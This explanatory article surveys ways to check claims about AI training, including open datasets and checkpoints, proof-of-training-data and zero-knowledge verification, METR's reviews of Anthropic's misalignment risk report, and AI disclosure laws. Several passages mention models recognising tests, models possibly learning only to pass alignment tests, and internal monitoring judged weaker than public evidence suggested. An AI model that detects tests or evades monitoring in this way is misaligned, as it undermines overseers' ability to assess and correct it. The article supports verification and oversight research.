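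How much the argument matters also depends on the claim. A hospital that wants to know whether its assistant is safe for patients has to test it with the real prompts, tools and staff, while someone who wants to know what a criminal could do with the downloaded weights has to test them without filters.

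## What data, logs and developer cooperation add

Researchers who have only the weights can sometimes show that a model's training data included a particular book, but they can hardly ever show that the data left something out. If they also have the data, they can search it. A few developers publish their data, logs and earlier checkpoints. Others show private material to chosen reviewers, and some new laws require developers to disclose some of this material.

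### Fully open models

Suppose a developer says it removed instructions for making nerve agents from its training text. If the text is public, anyone can search it for such instructions. A thorough search that finds none is strong evidence for the claim, although a search for exact phrases will miss rewordings.

Ai2 offers a search tool called OlmoTrace for its fully open models, including OLMo 3. It finds long passages in a model's answer that also occur word for word in the training data, and shows the documents that contain them. A match does not prove that the document caused the answer, because Liu and colleagues found that models can complete some passages without having seen an exact copy.

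Researchers can establish what causes a model's behavior by changing the data and repeating part of the training. Biderman and colleagues (2023), who built the Pythia models, resumed training from late checkpoints after replacing masculine pronouns in the remaining text with feminine ones. The retrained models showed less gender bias on standard tests. The researchers could have measured the bias from the final weights alone, but they needed the training data and earlier checkpoints to trace it to the pronouns.

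Data from the later stages of training is the most useful material for questions about alignment. *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes Apertus 1.5, a pair of models with 8 and 70 billion parameters from a group of Swiss public institutions. The group published a list of all the training datasets with their versions, the instruction examples, and the pairs of answers used for preference training. It also published a charter of the principles the models are supposed to follow.

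Separate checkpoints show the models after each main stage of post-training. The last stage for the smaller model trained it to follow the charter. A researcher can run the same test on the checkpoints from just before and just after this stage, and attribute any difference to it. The preference pairs let researchers read which answers the training favoured instead of inferring them from the finished model. Researchers still have to test what the model learned from the pairs.

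The largest release of this kind is the K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026), from the Institute of Foundation Models at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. It consists of six models with 0.9 to 375 billion parameters, 380 checkpoints, 21.6 terabytes of training data, the logs of 58 training runs, and the code. In two pairs of models, both members of the pair were trained on identical batches of text. If one model in such a pair has a habit that the other lacks, the pre-training text alone cannot explain it. Researchers outside the companies that make Kimi and Qwen cannot rule out that the pre-training text alone explains a difference between those models.

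The documentation also records earlier problems that someone who tested only the finished models might never discover. After long training, the smaller K2-Horizon models tended to get stuck repeating themselves, so the team added a short stage that trained them on pairs of answers taken from their own loops.

For the later stages of training, however, the K2 Team published the programs that produced the examples instead of the examples. Rerunning a program that uses a language model to write examples will probably produce similar examples, but not identical ones. An auditor could therefore learn what sort of behaviour the team wanted to teach, but could not rule out that the team's training set contained a few odd examples.

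### Tying published data to published weights

An audit of published data is useful only if it is the data the developer trained on. A developer could publish a cleaned copy of its dataset, or leave out a collection of pirated books. Researchers could check by repeating the training run, but that would cost as much as the original. A log of the run is not enough either, because Thudi and colleagues showed that a developer can forge one to within small numerical errors.

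Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, propose a procedure for what they call proof of training data:

1. Before training, the developer computes a random seed from the dataset. The seed fixes the starting weights and the order in which the model will see the examples.
2. During training, the developer saves a checkpoint after each segment of the data.
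3. Afterwards, the developer gives the auditor the data, the code and settings, and all the checkpoints.
4. The auditor recomputes the seed, checks the starting weights and the order, and runs a cheap memorisation test on every segment.
5. The auditor retrains a few suspicious segments and checks that the results come close to the recorded checkpoints.

The seed makes forgery much harder. A forger needs to pick either examples that push a particular set of weights in a chosen direction or starting weights that are already close to the target. Under this procedure, the developer has to choose the data before it knows the starting weights or the order of the data, and any later change to the data changes both. Choi and colleagues argue, but do not prove, that nobody could efficiently get around this.

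The memorisation test uses the fact that a model briefly overfits to whatever it has just seen. For a text d and a checkpoint W, memorisation is

M(d, W) = average loss on held-out texts − loss on d

A model's memorisation of a data segment d can be measured as M, its average loss on texts it never saw minus its average loss on d. If those losses are 3.0 and 2.8, M is 0.2. In experiments on the small GPT-2 and on Pythia models with 70 million and one billion parameters, memorisation of a segment peaked at the first checkpoint after the model trained on it and then faded. The pattern was clearer in the larger Pythia model. If a developer invents a checkpoint or assigns the wrong data to it, the peak should be missing.

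The same measurement gives an upper bound on how much of the claimed data a developer could have skipped. The auditor calculates how much M rose for each text between two checkpoints, then finds the value below which 10% of the held-out texts fall. Texts that the model trained on should seldom fall below that value. If 4% of the claimed texts do, the developer skipped at most about 40% of the segment (4% divided by 10%), and if 0.5% do, at most about 5%.

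Choi and colleagues estimate that their checks can add as little as 1.3% to the computing used for the original run. An auditor using so little computing will almost certainly miss a dataset that differs from the real one in only a few examples. This is a serious gap for alignment, because a few examples can train a model to behave badly, as Naseh and colleagues showed with censorship. Fine-tuning takes far less computing than pre-training, though, so an auditor might be able to rerun that stage completely.

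Outsiders can already apply part of the procedure to fully open models. The Pythia result is some evidence that EleutherAI published the data it used, since the memorisation peaks would probably not line up with the wrong text. The test may be less sensitive on a release such as K2-Horizon. Its largest model has 68 checkpoints over about 17 trillion tokens, so the model may have partly forgotten a text before the team saved the next checkpoint.

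### Proving a training run without revealing it

An auditor who follows this procedure sees the developer's data and weights, which many companies would refuse to show anyone. A zero-knowledge proof lets the developer prove that it carried out a computation correctly without revealing the private information used in it.

Such proofs have so far been much too slow for training. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) cites an earlier analysis that estimated an overhead of about 500,000 times relative to training alone. One existing system takes about 250 seconds to prove a single fine-tuning step on a model with 13 billion parameters, and a full training run involves millions of much larger steps.

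Their design saves work by checking random samples. Before training, the developer publishes a short code, called a hash, computed from the architecture, dataset and starting weights. Any change to these would change the hash. During training, it also publishes hashes of intermediate results from every layer at every step. A device on the cluster's network separately hashes the traffic between machines, so that the developer cannot invent records of a run that never took place.

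An auditor can then challenge any step. The developer reruns it from stored weights and produces a proof that the values match the published hashes and that a random sample of the calculations is correct. The developer could also prove statements about the whole run, such as how much computing it used or that the data had passed a certain filter. This kind of proof could settle OpenAI's claim to have filtered hazardous biology out of gpt-oss's training data, if the filter itself were good.

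The table compares what the two methods require developers to record.

| Record | Choi and colleagues | Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The full dataset in order, for the auditor to read | A hash of the dataset, published before training |
| Starting point | A seed computed from the dataset | Hashes of the architecture and starting weights |
| Progress | A checkpoint after each segment | Hashes of six sets of values per layer at every step |
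| Outside witness | None | Hashes of traffic between machines |
| Material for reruns | The same checkpoints, code and settings | Weights from every recent step, and older checkpoints with the settings needed to replay them |

Developers routinely save checkpoints, but they cannot go back and choose a seed or publish a commitment for a finished run. Neither method can therefore give a full proof for a model trained without these preparations.

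Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the extra work would add 2–10% to the cost of training a model such as Llama 3.1 405B, or $2–10 million on a budget of $100 million. Most of this is the cost of making the calculations exactly repeatable, which they report slowed a seven-billion-parameter Llama model on eight processors by 1.6–8.2%. Storing the weights from the last 100 steps of the 405B model would take 81 terabytes, a modest amount for a company of Meta's size.

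Nobody has run the complete system. The figures for large models are targets, and one common way of splitting a model across processors currently loses 64–89% of its communication speed when results have to be exactly repeatable. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think they could have a working prototype in about three years, and they list thirteen problems to solve first.

The design also covers only the pre-training of dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. It does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, or reinforcement learning. A developer could prove what text its model was pre-trained on, but outsiders would still have to trust its account of what it rewarded during reinforcement learning.

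### What reviewers see inside a closed developer

Developers of closed models sometimes show reviewers private material under an agreement. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives such reviewers an unusually detailed argument to examine. It argues, through eight main claims, that Anthropic's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. One claim is that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour in general is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Anthropic supports this with its experience of earlier models, its tests of the current ones and an analysis of its training processes. Someone with only the weights could repeat many of the tests but could not examine the training processes.

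*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes METR's October review as relatively lightweight. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the document, without the broader access to Anthropic's information that METR later received. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it but did neither. METR made only minor changes to the wording and method in response to Anthropic's comments.

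Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the overall risk low as of July 2026. But they based this mainly on the models not yet being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less on the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

The private material changed the reviewers' view of one safeguard, Anthropic's monitoring of its models. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think this monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Weights contain no information about a company's monitoring, so outsiders could not have discovered this from a download. The reviewers had no comparable evidence about the models' aims. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its report that its models may recognise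 tests more often than it believes, and a reviewer inside the company faces this problem just as a graduate student with an open-weight model does.

An earlier review shows that cooperation can expose plain mistakes. In May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the models, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR judged that Anthropic's report did not support its conclusion, but still agreed with the conclusion because METR's own tests and the lack of public reports of such automation supported it.

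Anthropic has since given METR more access. On 15 October, it announced that six METR staff were getting nearly the same access to its internal tools and systems as its own risk assessors, along with company hardware and desks, as 春夏冬 reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026). According to the article's headline, Anthropic cannot veto publication of the METR staff's risk analysis.

METR saw extensive non-public data for a November review of Anthropic's claims about automated research. METR again agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk had been low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

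The public cannot fully check that judgement. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that even the researchers at both organisations who had seen it remained very uncertain about it.

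In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but is writing for herself, argues that reviewers should investigate open questions for now rather than aim for verification. She thinks companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify or disprove, and that there is no settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control. Training may simply have taught models to do well on alignment tests. She wants reviewers to publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that other scientists can disagree with their judgement and tell good reviewers from lenient ones.

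Publishing the evidence would solve only part of the problem, because the developer also decides whether reviewers get access again. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) examined twelve African evaluation projects and found that teams who designed their own tests but depended on others' infrastructure were at most partly independent. They argue that evaluators need to be able to publish freely and repeat their tests over time. Anyone with a downloaded model can do both. METR has seen far more of Anthropic's work than a downloaded model would reveal, but it needs Anthropic's permission to look again.

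### Disclosure and audits required by law

Four recent laws oblige some developers to disclose information whether or not they want to cooperate.

| Law | Main disclosures | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A public summary of the training content, a copyright policy, and technical documents for regulators | The European Commission can evaluate models itself |
| California's SB 53 | A public safety framework, and reports of critical safety incidents within 15 days | No compulsory audit |
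| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A public safety framework, and incident reports within 72 hours | No compulsory audit |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Similar to the other two states | Annual independent audits from 2028 |

The state laws apply to developers of the most advanced models, whether or not they publish the weights. They place the heaviest duties on large companies, defined in California and New York as those with annual revenue above $500 million. A company such as Meta can therefore be subject to these laws for an open-weight model, while most of the duties do not apply to a small laboratory or a public project such as Apertus. California also forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models, which gives companies a reason to be careful even about claims that outsiders cannot test.

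The EU's rules apply to all companies that offer a general-purpose model in the EU, including Chinese companies. The rules partly exempt models under free and open-source licences. Developers of these models must still publish the summary of training content, which names the main datasets and the most heavily used websites but not individual documents. They have to prepare the technical documents only if the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, in which case they must also test it for dangerous behaviour and report serious incidents.

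The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10²⁵. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute at six operations per token for each active parameter. K2-Horizon's largest model has about 23.6 billion active parameters and was trained on roughly 17 trillion tokens, which comes to about 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations, or a quarter of the threshold. A mixture-of-experts model can therefore compete with leading open-weight systems while staying well below the threshold. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues note that regulators also depend on developers to report these totals.

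The exemption matters for claims about training objectives because the technical documents must include what the model is designed to optimise for, which outsiders cannot recover from the weights. Regulators can demand these documents, but the Act does not require developers to publish them, and developers of open-source models below the threshold do not have to write them.
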